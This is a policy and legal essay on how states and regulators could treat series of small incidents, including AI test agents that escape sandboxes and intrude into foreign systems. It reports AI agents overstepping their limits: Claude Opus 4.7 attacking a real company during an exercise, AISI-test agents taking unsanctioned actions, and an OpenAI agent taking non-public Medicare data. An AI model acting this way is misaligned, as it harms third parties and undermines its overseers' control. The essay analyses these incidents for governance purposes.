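Lawyers disagree about which obligations a state can breach through a series of acts. The Commission's commentary limits Article 15 to obligations that are systematic by nature, such as the bans on genocide, apartheid and crimes against humanity. One racist arrest is not apartheid, for example, because apartheid is by definition a system of such acts. James Crawford, who guided the final text, shared this narrow view. On the wide view, a composite act can breach any obligation unless a special rule excludes it. Roberto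 Ago, who worked on the articles before Crawford, thought that most wrongful acts of states were chains of smaller acts.

Just Security defends the wide view, arguing that the commentary's examples are only illustrations and that Article 15 describes a type of breach, not a type of obligation. Its best evidence is that tribunals have found composite breaches of ordinary obligations. In *creeping expropriation*, for instance, a government takes a foreign investor's business through a series of small steps, such as a new tax, a cancelled permit and a frozen bank account. Tribunals have also found composite breaches of the rule against denying foreigners justice and of a duty to exercise sovereignty over archipelagic waters reasonably.

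The text gives the narrow view some support, contrary to what the essay says. The words "defined in aggregate as wrongful" suggest that some other rule has to define the series as wrongful. But the ban on uncompensated expropriation arguably does this, because it forbids a result, the loss of the property, however many steps the government takes to bring it about. A rule against significant harmful effects on another state's territory could work in the same way, but a rule against a particular kind of act, such as arresting an ambassador, could not, because each arrest already breaks it.

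Sometimes repetition matters only as evidence. A single act of racial discrimination is unlawful, but a lawyer may need evidence of twenty similar acts to prove that it was discrimination. In *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights held that a practice of mistreating detainees was not a separate violation from the individual ones. The practice did change the procedure, because Ireland could complain about it without each detainee first going through the British courts.

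### Three judgments on accumulated attacks

The International Court of Justice has considered accumulation in three cases about self-defence. The state that relied on self-defence lost the argument each time.

The first was the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and claimed to be defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. Nicaraguan forces had crossed into Honduras and Costa Rica, and the Court asked whether these incursions amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack. It said it had too little information about them to decide, and it rejected the American claim. The word "collectively" implies that incursions could add up to an armed attack.

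In *Oil Platforms*, the Court went further and asked whether a missile strike on the tanker *Sea Isle City* was an armed attack "either in itself or in combination" with other attacks. American warships had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, after the missile strike and after a mine damaged an American frigate. The United States presented the strike as the latest in a series of attacks. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that Iran was responsible for all of them, but concluded that even together they were not an armed attack on the United States.

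The International Court of Justice (2003) considered the mine separately. It accepted that mining a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence, but found the evidence that Iran had laid this mine inconclusive. It also found that the American attacks were neither necessary nor proportionate.

The series failed partly because the Court doubted that anyone had aimed the attacks at the United States. The missile had allegedly come from more than 100 kilometres away, so whoever fired it could have meant only to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. There was also no evidence that a minelaying ship cited by the United States had been targeting American vessels in particular. William Taft, then legal adviser to the US State Department, later objected that the law of self-defence does not require an attack to be aimed at a particular state. His objection has some force, since a state that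 mines a busy shipping lane knows that it will hit somebody. But if the Court's remarks are good law, they would make it difficult to treat the actions of wandering AI agents as an armed attack. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company shared a name with the fictional target of an exercise, which is even further from aiming at a particular country.

In *Armed Activities* (2005), Uganda argued that it had sent troops deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo in response to a series of cross-border attacks. Rebels had carried out the attacks, and the Court found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved. The Court said that even if the attacks were cumulative in character, they were still not attributable to the Congo. Uganda's argument had therefore already failed when the Court added, in passing, that capturing airports and towns hundreds of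 kilometres from the border did not seem a proportionate or necessary response.

Just Security reads these judgments as implicit support for accumulation. That reading is fair, because the Court would have had no reason to ask whether the attacks collectively reached the threshold if it thought attacks could never be added together. But the Court has never found that a series of small attacks amounted to an armed attack, or said how many it would take. The claims failed because the evidence was weak, the targets were in doubt and attribution was missing. A government complaining about AI agents would face all three problems.

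### What governments say about cyber operations

NATO's members agreed at their Brussels summit in June 2021 that the cumulative impact of significant malicious cyber activities might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. NATO's governing council would decide case by case whether to invoke Article 5, the treaty clause that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. The allies did not say how much activity would be enough, probably because an adversary could use a published threshold to judge how far it could safely go.

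Several governments have published their own positions. Defense One (2021) describes those of France and Britain, and Just Security describes those of Austria, Belgium, Canada and Singapore.

| Government | What a series could amount to | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| France | An armed attack | Combined effects are grave enough, or the cyberattacks accompany a physical armed attack; the attacks are coordinated |
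| Singapore | An armed attack | One attacker, or several acting in concert |
| Belgium | An armed attack | Links in time, source and cause |
| Austria | An armed attack | Affirms the doctrine |
| Canada | A breach of sovereignty | Harmful effects of the series pass the threshold, though no single activity does |
| Britain | An internationally wrongful act | The activities form part of a wider pattern |

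Defense One groups the British position with the French one, but the passage it quotes from the British statement does not mention armed attacks. The passage says that activities that stop almost at once may be part of a pattern that is collectively wrongful and justifies "a response". That response could be a countermeasure.

The positions of France, Singapore and Belgium all require some connection between the attackers, or a common source. An AI regulator would benefit from grouping incidents differently, for example by a behaviour that models from several countries share. A foreign ministry usually has no reason to group them that way, because no single state is behind the incidents.

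By mid-2026 all but five of NATO's 32 members had published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to ComplexDiscovery, a trade news site. Publishing even a vague position has some value. The Government of Canada says such statements can reduce the risk of misunderstanding and escalation, which is a reasonable answer to the worry that any talk of adding incidents together will escalate tensions.

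Paul Ducheine, a Dutch brigadier-general at NATO's Defence College, would go further than any of these governments. In *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (Lieber Institute, 2026), an essay written in a personal capacity, he imagines three events on one day in 2031. A compromised Apple update disables payments across Europe, ransomware halts trains and leads to a fatal collision, and sabotage cuts off Stockholm's power in winter. Investigators trace the events to Belarusian internet addresses, a hacking group with ties to Russian intelligence, and three people with Russian and Belarusian diplomatic papers. In his scenario, NATO adds together the attacks, the victims and the attackers, and declares a single armed attack.

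He accepts that the attackers must be sufficiently related, for example through a common goal or a coordinated campaign under some form of unified command. His argument is weak here because his hypothetical evidence shows ties between the attackers but little sign of command. He compares the situation with an invasion by two members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, for which NATO would probably have blamed the whole pact. But those countries had signed a treaty and shared a command, and investigators of a cyber campaign would still have to prove that kind of link.

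### Adding up lesser wrongs

Just Security mainly argues that accumulation should apply to lesser wrongs as well as armed attacks. It treats accumulation of events as simply Article 15 applied to the law on force. It argues that there is no principled reason to add up small acts only when self-defence is at stake, since the bans on breaching sovereignty, intervening and using force all protect related interests.

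The essay addresses ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. According to one study it cites, gangs claimed 6,883 attacks in 2025, 19 per cent more than the year before. Suppose a state helps gangs attack 400 small businesses in a neighbouring country. Each attack closes one firm for three days, which few governments would treat as a breach of sovereignty. Together, the firms lose 1,200 days of business, and the neighbour might reasonably say that the whole campaign had significant effects on its territory.

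Canada's position supports this directly, but the other state practice the essay cites is weaker evidence. Ecuador complained to the International Court of Justice about herbicide drifting over its border from thousands of spraying flights, and Costa Rica complained about a long campaign of dredging and clearing vegetation on disputed land. As parties to the disputes, both states had an obvious interest in making these arguments. The Court never ruled on Ecuador's complaint because Ecuador settled with Colombia.

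The main objection to accumulation is the legal scholar Christian Tams's warning that it could produce an "open-ended license to use force". A government that wants a war can nearly always find past incidents to add up, and this gets easier the further back it is allowed to look. Just Security replies that this danger does not arise when a state adds up breaches of sovereignty or coercive interventions, because neither by itself permits force in self-defence.

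The reply works as long as the adding stops there, but Just Security also says the same logic applies all the way up to armed attack and aggression. A government that has spent years compiling minor breaches would be tempted to use the list to justify using force. It would help to require that any series said to amount to an armed attack consist of uses of force, so that stolen files could never contribute to a case for bombing. Countermeasures can do damage too. If a state wrongly decides that ten intrusions were one campaign, its countermeasure is itself unlawful, and the other side may answer with its own. Just Security concedes that without better tests for what makes a series, accumulation could become a licence for countermeasures.

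Those tests would be hard to apply. The lawyer Marco Roscini has pointed out that a competent attacker will try to make a campaign look like unrelated incidents. AI agents make this easier, because each may use different methods and there may be no human operator whose habits would link the incidents.

### Ten intrusions by one company's agents

Suppose a private company in Country A tests hacking agents, and between January and October the agents escape and enter ten computer systems in Country B, seven belonging to businesses and three to public bodies. One intrusion takes the tax authority's website offline for an afternoon. Nobody is hurt, nothing physical breaks, and no person wanted any of it to happen.

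International law does not treat the conduct of private people and firms as the conduct of their state, since otherwise every government would be responsible for every burglary its citizens committed. A break-in by the company is therefore not an act of Country A merely because the company has its headquarters there, or because Country A licenses it, taxes it or gives it research grants. Government ownership alone would not be enough either.

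Under Article 8 of the Commission's articles, the intrusions would become Country A's acts if the company was acting on Country A's instructions or under its direction or control. This standard is hard to meet. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that paying for and equipping the contras did not make the United States responsible for all their acts, which would have required "effective control" of the particular operations. Similarly, the intrusions remain the company's acts if Country A's spy agency pays it to develop better hacking agents, but they become the state's if an officer at the agency chooses the ten targets.

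The difficult case lies between these two. Suppose the agency tells the company to attack a sealed practice network, and the agents go on to attack systems outside it. A state that gives lawful instructions to a private firm does not generally take on the risk that the firm will carry them out unlawfully. Whether the state is responsible depends on whether the excess was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. This is usually easy to judge with people, but much harder with an agent that breaks into a stranger's server to finish its assigned task.

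If a government body had run the tests, attribution would be simpler, because a state is responsible for its own organs even when they exceed their authority. The agents' autonomy would probably not relieve the state of responsibility. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that attribution always depends on human conduct, but that the relevant conduct may be the decision to deploy a system rather than anything its operator did later. If a machine runs almost by itself after deployment, the state is responsible through the people who decided to use it and set its limits. She also considers treating a very autonomous AI as an agent of the state, but is wary of this because it would imply that the AI has a kind of legal personality.

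Of the cases from 2026, AISI's test therefore has the clearest link to a state. AISI is part of the British government, and its staff connected the agents to the internet, so the 19 unsanctioned actions could well count as British conduct. But attribution alone does not make conduct unlawful, and an unsuccessful attempt to get bad code past a volunteer has hardly any effect on another state's territory.

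Country A could also become responsible for the intrusions after they happen. Under Article 11, a state is responsible for private conduct that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Iranian government endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the International Court held that this made the occupation an act of Iran. A minister in Country A calling the agents' work impressive would not meet this test, but the government almost certainly would if it ordered the company to keep its access and offered to end that access in return for a trade deal. Regret is not necessarily a defence, because a state can adopt conduct that it tried to prevent, provided it clearly accepts responsibility. An official drafting an apology should therefore distinguish "we are sorry this happened" from "we accept responsibility for it".

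Even if all ten intrusions were attributed to Country A, they would fall far short of an armed attack, singly or together. They killed nobody and did no physical damage, and they coerced nobody unless Country A used them as a bargaining chip. Country B could plausibly claim at most a breach of sovereignty. Under Canada's approach, it could combine the tax authority's outage with the effects of the other nine intrusions. The lack of intent would not necessarily defeat this claim because, as Boutin notes, state responsibility requires fault only if the particular rule does.

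### What repeated notice adds

Country A can also breach its own duties even if the intrusions are never attributable to it. The classic case is *Corfu Channel* (1949), about British warships that hit mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. The court said that every state has an obligation not to knowingly allow its territory "to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States". Lawyers call the effort this requires *due diligence*.

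Repetition changes what a state knows. Suppose Country B writes to Country A after the third intrusion and again after the sixth, each time enclosing logs that identify the company. Before the first letter, Country A may have known nothing, and under the *Corfu Channel* judgment, a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew what was happening there. After the second letter, it cannot claim ignorance. When the intrusions happen therefore matters more than how many there are, and one intrusion after a clear warning may be worse for Country A than six before it.

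A state can meet its duty of due diligence by making a reasonable effort, even if that effort fails. Country A could demand the company's records, order the company to stop testing until it had isolated the tests properly, and send someone to check. If it did this and the agents got out again through an unknown flaw, it would probably have met its duty. If it filed both letters and did nothing, the last four intrusions would be strong evidence of its own failure to act. Article 15 mentions omissions as well as actions, so Country B could try to present repeated inaction as a composite act, but it would rarely need to, because one clear failure after a warning may already be a breach.

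What counts as reasonable also depends on what a state can do. In *Armed Activities*, the Court declined to treat the Congolese government's inaction against rebels in a remote border region as toleration, because neither it nor Uganda's government could stop them. A government with a working regulator and an AI company in its capital would find it hard to use that excuse. Boutin adds that a state must still regulate companies within its jurisdiction when they operate in many countries, though she is writing mainly about human rights duties.

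It is uncertain how far any of this binds states in cyberspace. France and Germany accept due diligence as a legal obligation there. Britain and the United States do not think enough states have treated it as law to make it binding in cyber operations. The United States also has the most AI testing to supervise, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American.

Even on the French and German view, the "knowingly" requirement may be hard to meet. Every government has known since July 2026 that test agents can escape and attack strangers, but this general knowledge of a risk is weaker than knowing that one company's agents are inside another country's tax authority. A victim state that wants to rely on due diligence later should therefore report each intrusion to the home government as soon as it finds it, even if the intrusion is too minor to complain about publicly.

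## Diplomatic thresholds for repeated incidents short of force

Reporting a minor intrusion to the company's home government is about the mildest diplomatic step. A foreign ministry facing a run of small incidents can take several stronger steps short of force. Most need no legal justification, though some sanctions do because they can breach a trade treaty. The difficulty is choosing a step that fits how much the ministry knows.

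### From a private question to sanctions

In a *private inquiry*, an embassy asks the other government what happened and whether it knew. A *formal protest* is an official complaint that usually asks for something, such as an explanation or a promise to stop. A *request for consultation* asks the other side to send officials to discuss the problem. In a *public attribution*, a government names whoever it holds responsible. *Sanctions* include frozen assets, travel bans and limits on trade. A cumulative trigger could attach to each step, for example like this:

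| Step | Possible trigger | Cost if the incidents turn out to be unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Private inquiry | A second intrusion from the same country within six months, whatever the cause | A few hours of officials' time |
| Formal protest | Another intrusion after the home government had notice | Some embarrassment |
| Request for consultation | Three incidents with the same failed safeguard, even at different companies | A wasted meeting |
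| Public attribution to a state | Several intrusions that evidence ties to that state | A false accusation that is hard to withdraw |
| Sanctions | Deliberate intrusions that continue after a protest | Economic damage and probably retaliation |

Accidents can count toward the first three steps, because officials can ask a question or hold a meeting without showing that anyone was at fault. The last two steps require evidence that the same actor was behind the incidents, and normally evidence of intent.

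The United States came close to the last step in 2015, after years of trade secret theft that it blamed on Chinese hackers. In April President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions for significant malicious cyber activity, and by September officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Obama and President Xi Jinping then agreed that neither government would hack to steal business secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by groups it believed to be in China had fallen, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, so the threat of sanctions can explain only part of it.

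### Salami tactics

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling used the example of a child to illustrate *salami tactics*, in which someone gets what they want through a series of steps that each seem too small to fight over. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He wades about, goes a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

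A rival state can escalate in the same way. It might break into a water company's billing system, then its staff records, then the computers that show the pressure in the pipes. Each step is hardly worse than the previous one, which the victim let pass. This is the self-torturer's problem, except that an opponent chooses each step and watches for a reaction.

A cumulative trigger can stop a rival from repeating small intrusions, because the response no longer depends on the size of the latest one. If a government announces that it will expel diplomats after the fifth intrusion in a year, the rival cannot expect the same response to the fifth as to the fourth. However, the rival may conclude that the first four will go unpunished. The government can reduce this problem by responding to every intrusion in some small way, such as a private complaint, and reserving expulsion for the fifth.

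Schelling thought that limits hold best where there is an obvious break. "No gas" is a simple rule for a war, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. "No entry to hospital control systems" is similarly simple, but "no more than four intrusions" lacks an obvious break because the fifth intrusion is no different in kind from the first four.

### Precise limits and vague ones

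Political scientists have studied *red lines*, limits that a government says others must not cross, mostly through past crises over territory and weapons. Dan Altman found that since 1918 states have seized land without asking in more than a hundred cases, but have obtained it by threats in only about a dozen. In *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), he argues that states get around an opponent's red lines when those lines are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or impossible to verify. In his main case, the Berlin crisis of 1948, the Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin. The Western allies flew in supplies instead, and the Soviets could have stopped the flights only by attacking the planes.

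A limit of five AI intrusions could have four weaknesses. The number is arbitrary, "intrusion" is imprecise until someone defines it, the limit is incomplete if it covers ministries but not their contractors, and victims who do not notice the intrusions cannot verify that anyone has crossed it.

Vague limits, by contrast, make it easier to let small violations pass. In August 2012 President Obama warned Syria's government that seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons in use would change his calculations. Small attacks followed. By June 2013 American intelligence agencies estimated that these had killed 100 to 150 people, and Obama promised more support for the Syrian opposition. That August a far larger attack near Damascus killed hundreds, or more than 1,400 by the American count. Obama threatened air strikes, then accepted a Russian proposal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons.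 The phrase "a whole bunch" had given Washington an easy reason not to act on the small attacks, though nobody can be sure that Syria's leaders were testing how much it allowed. A precise limit, such as any use at all, would have forced a decision in the spring, when the evidence was still in dispute.

Leaders seem to prefer vague threats. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined crises since 1945 in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and found that leaders seldom made threats so clear that they could not back out. This evidence concerns deliberate moves by states and applies poorly to unintended acts. A test agent that gets out of its sandbox is not probing for the point at which Australia will react. But the company that runs it can respond to a rule if it knows what the rule is, so it would make sense to publish precise limits for companies' accidents, including how soon they must tell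 the victim. For hostile states, a government could announce that it counts small acts together without saying how many would trigger a response, much as NATO has done.

The best-known attempt to set limits for AI itself is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, initially signed it, asking governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and enforce them robustly. Its organisers suggested examples such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons, on systems that copy themselves without permission, and on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. The Call itself did not choose the lines.

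Most of the year's break-ins would fall short of these examples. The agents at Hugging Face were certainly out of control, but an AI hosting company is less critical than a power grid. Such a high threshold is defensible for a treaty, because governments are far more likely to agree on catastrophes than on stolen credentials, but it leaves lesser incidents uncounted. Even this narrow version has little chance of being agreed by the deadline. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump declared in November that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

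### When accidents look like a campaign

A government alert to salami tactics may see them where there are none. Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), argued that people tend to see other governments as more centralised and coordinated than they are, so blunders by separate offices look like parts of a plan.

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into a series of American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, and the deputy defence secretary called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. Investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and another in Israel. The officials were right that the intrusions were connected, but wrong to suspect a government because of the timing.

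AI accidents make this mistake easier, partly because testing is concentrated in a few countries. Suppose Country A hosts 80 per cent of the world's tests of hacking agents. If five unrelated accidents hit Country B, there is about a one in three chance that all five came from Country A (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An analyst in Country B who sees five intrusions from one rival would probably not consider that rival's share of the world's tests. The intrusions may also look alike if they come from copies of one model.

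If Country B replies with sanctions, Country A, which ordered nothing, will see them as an unprovoked attack on its industry. Asking Country A privately first might prevent this, but it may honestly answer that it knows nothing about the intrusions. OpenAI took about a week to link its own agents to the Hugging Face incident, and the American government could hardly have known sooner. Officials should not treat a first denial as proof of bad faith, though a refusal to investigate would be more suspicious.

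### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The American and Soviet navies had repeated incidents short of force in the 1960s. Their ships shadowed one another closely, pilots flew low over the other side's decks, and crews aimed guns and missile launchers at each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. Some of these encounters were deliberate harassment and others were bad seamanship, and the crew of the other ship could not always tell which.

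In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Incidents at Sea Agreement* in Moscow. Its rules concern conduct, so neither side had to prove what the other had intended. Ships following another ship must stay far enough away to avoid risking a collision, and crews may not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Captains use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do. Each navy reports collisions and other incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, which kept most complaints between the navies and away from foreign ministers. Delegations meet every year to review the incidents, and they kept meeting even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact stopped.

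The Soviet side wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships. The Americans refused, and the agreement leaves the distance to captains' judgement. A fixed distance would have been easier to check, but a captain could have sailed just outside it all day and claimed to be obeying the rules.

Incidents between the American and Soviet navies appear to have become much rarer after the 1972 agreement. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), cites American navy figures of more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983. These figures come from one side, and relations between the two countries had already begun to improve by 1972, which may explain some of the drop. But the Soviet navy sailed more widely in the 1970s than before, so the number of incidents per encounter probably fell by more than the total. The agreement did not end deliberate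 confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

An AI version could use the same three parts. Instead of flags and lights, developers' agents could carry a label with the company's name and an emergency contact. Security staff on each side could have a direct line to one another, and a yearly meeting could review incidents too minor for a call. The comparison is limited because victims of an AI agent often notice nothing, unlike a captain who can see the ship that nearly hit him. Both navies also had roughly the same reasons to fear an accident, whereas nearly all the known agent break-ins have come from American companies.

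### Diseases that governments must always report

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, give health officials a more exact procedure for deciding which events to tell other countries about. As adopted in 2005, the procedure lists four diseases that a government must report to the World Health Organization even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, such as a cholera outbreak, officials answer four questions to decide whether to notify the organization.

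1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify within 24 hours of its assessment. The first question is partly cumulative, because one of its tests is whether the number of cases is large for that place and time.

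The head of the World Health Organization decides whether to declare an emergency separately from any notification, after hearing from experts, so a country that reports a single case is not accusing anyone or admitting fault. The procedure still depends on governments' willingness to report, and they know other countries may respond by closing borders. China told the organisation about SARS in February 2003, about three months after the outbreak began, and the rules were revised partly in response to that delay. The revised rules also allow the organisation to use unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them.

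An "always notify" list for AI might include an agent inside a nuclear plant's control system and an agent that its developer cannot stop. For other incidents, a version of the four questions would be more useful than a list.

### The Medicare portal

In the early morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages later tabled in parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it took both public and non-public files from the portal, which Services Australia runs.

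By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident while searching old test and training runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed an address where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. Staff there did not find the email until the following afternoon, and they confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

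| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days | Nobody, as far as is known |
| OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | OpenAI, then Services Australia |
| Prime minister's office to the public | About 5 days | Senior officials |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was in New York for the UN General Assembly, as was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Albanese phoned him, then told reporters about the breach. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese expressed "extreme concern" and said that OpenAI had taken far too long to report the incident and had done so in an unacceptable way. The published accounts describe a protest to the company but mention none to the American government. Australia thus complained to the company that could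 fix the problem and did not claim that Washington was responsible.

The Australian government played down the harm. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the files contained aggregate statistics and no patient records. In AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, he compares the agent to someone climbing a fence that was not especially high, but he was worried that it had done so without being asked.

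OpenAI apologised within days. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI would send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee. Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon said that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it would now notify victims immediately. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned that it is better to tell people early, even with incomplete information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and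 it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

The late notice probably did more than the harm to make the breach a matter for the prime minister. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese said in November that the direct implications were minor but the issue was still serious. If OpenAI had phoned the right official in August, a ministry could have handled much of it quietly. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator Head Topics, adds that Marles had met Altman about a week before the company notified the government. If that is right, OpenAI already knew about the breach when they met, but Marles did not.

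But delay cannot be the whole explanation. Many of the other organisations must also have heard late, since OpenAI was finding old incidents, yet hardly any of those cases led a head of government to protest publicly. Even with prompt notice, the victim would still have been a government, the system would have been one that Australians prize, and this would have been, according to Marles, the first known case of an AI agent breaking into the government's systems.

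Delay can itself cause harm, so contrasting the two is also a little misleading. While OpenAI investigated, the portal remained open to anyone else who found the same weakness. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Late notice also distorts incident counts. If a second developer's agent had entered the same portal in August, Australian officials would have thought it was the first breach.

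The case would have qualified for notification under the health regulations' four questions. The effect was not serious and trade restrictions were unlikely, but the event was unusual, and similar agents were entering systems in other countries. With two of the four answers yes, OpenAI would have had to report the event within 24 hours of assessing it, instead of the month it took. A foreign ministry could reasonably protest a developer's unexplained delay in reporting, even when the intrusion itself would not justify a protest.

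### The channel between the United States and China

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, their governments announced regular talks on AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House expected a meeting by November (Berkowitz, 26 September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also planned a channel for telling each other about AI incidents (Stan, 28 September 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

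Neither the US nor China appears to have published a threshold for using their planned AI incident channel. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested very different ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

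Triolo's threshold would have covered most of the year's confirmed break-ins, while Chan's would have covered hardly any. A channel at Triolo's level would carry so many trivial messages that the staff might stop reading them carefully. A channel at Chan's level could carry no messages during the weeks of small warnings that precede a disaster. The naval agreement suggests a way to avoid both problems. States could send an immediate alert for anything like the hospital case and a regular list of smaller intrusions for technical staff to review. A cumulative trigger could then move a matter from the list to an immediate alert, for instance when a third intrusion from one country reaches the other's public services.

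The governments would first have to find out about the incidents. Triolo pointed out that each country needs to require its large AI companies to report serious ones. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that this is the more urgent problem, because neither country's companies now supply the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. China's government has wide powers over its companies but divides their supervision among several agencies.

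Progress since September has been slow. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the United States and China were still establishing the direct channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described it as a proposal in development. Trump and Xi met again in China later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA.

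An unwritten understanding is a poor basis for a threshold, since each side can remember agreeing to a different number. Even a written threshold would depend on both sides being willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. Technical staff who already exchange lists of minor intrusions every month might be easier to reach in a crisis than a minister, which is a good reason to start by exchanging reports of small incidents.

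## What happens when the threshold is crossed, and how companies adapt

When a developer's incidents cross a threshold, the rule can either prescribe the regulator's next step or require the regulator to review the cases and decide what to do. The regulator's response also affects later incident counts, because a company that expects reports to bring trouble has a reason to file fewer of them.

### Automatic response or duty to review

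An *automatic response* depends only on the number of incidents. For example, a fifth break-in within six months might trigger an outside audit, whatever the regulator thinks of the company. Under a *duty to review*, the fifth break-in obliges officials to look at all five together and decide what, if anything, to do.

Automatic responses guard against the gradual acceptance of warning signs that Diane Vaughan described at NASA. They also protect regulators from lobbying, because regulators have no discretion over the response. But a formula treats five mistakes by one careless contractor the same as five escapes by an increasingly capable model. Reviewers can tell these cases apart, but the threshold achieves nothing if they always find a reason to wait.

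The choice depends largely on the cost of a false alarm. The invented regulator who watches 20 companies, one of them newly dangerous, could expect about eight false alarms a year with a threshold of seven incidents a quarter, and fewer than two with a threshold of nine. Suppose answering an information request costs a company €20,000 and halting its training for two weeks costs €50 million. With the lower threshold, false alarms would cost companies about €170,000 a year if they led to requests and about €420 million if they led to halts. A low threshold and an automatic response therefore suit a request for logs, but a halt needs stronger evidence and somebody's judgement.

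A regulator can also combine the two by making the response automatic unless a senior official overrides it and publishes the reasons.

### The Action Matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used such a system since 2000. The NRC gives each inspection finding at a power plant a colour for its safety significance: Green for very low, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. Plant owners report performance indicators every quarter, which receive colours in the same way. The NRC then uses the colours to place the plant in one of five columns in a table called the *Action Matrix*. The current criteria are in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), issued on 14 May.

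| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows | Who meets the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the owner identified itself | Normal inspections | No special meeting |
| 2 | Other White results | The owner analyses the causes, and an extra inspection checks the analysis | A branch chief or division director |
| 3 | One Yellow result | A deeper inspection, including the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends | The regional administrator |
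| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | The broadest inspection, an outside assessment of safety culture and written commitments; possibly an order | The agency's top operations officials, and normally the commissioners within six months |
| 5 | The NRC judges performance unacceptable | An order to shut down | The same officials, and the commissioners before any restart |

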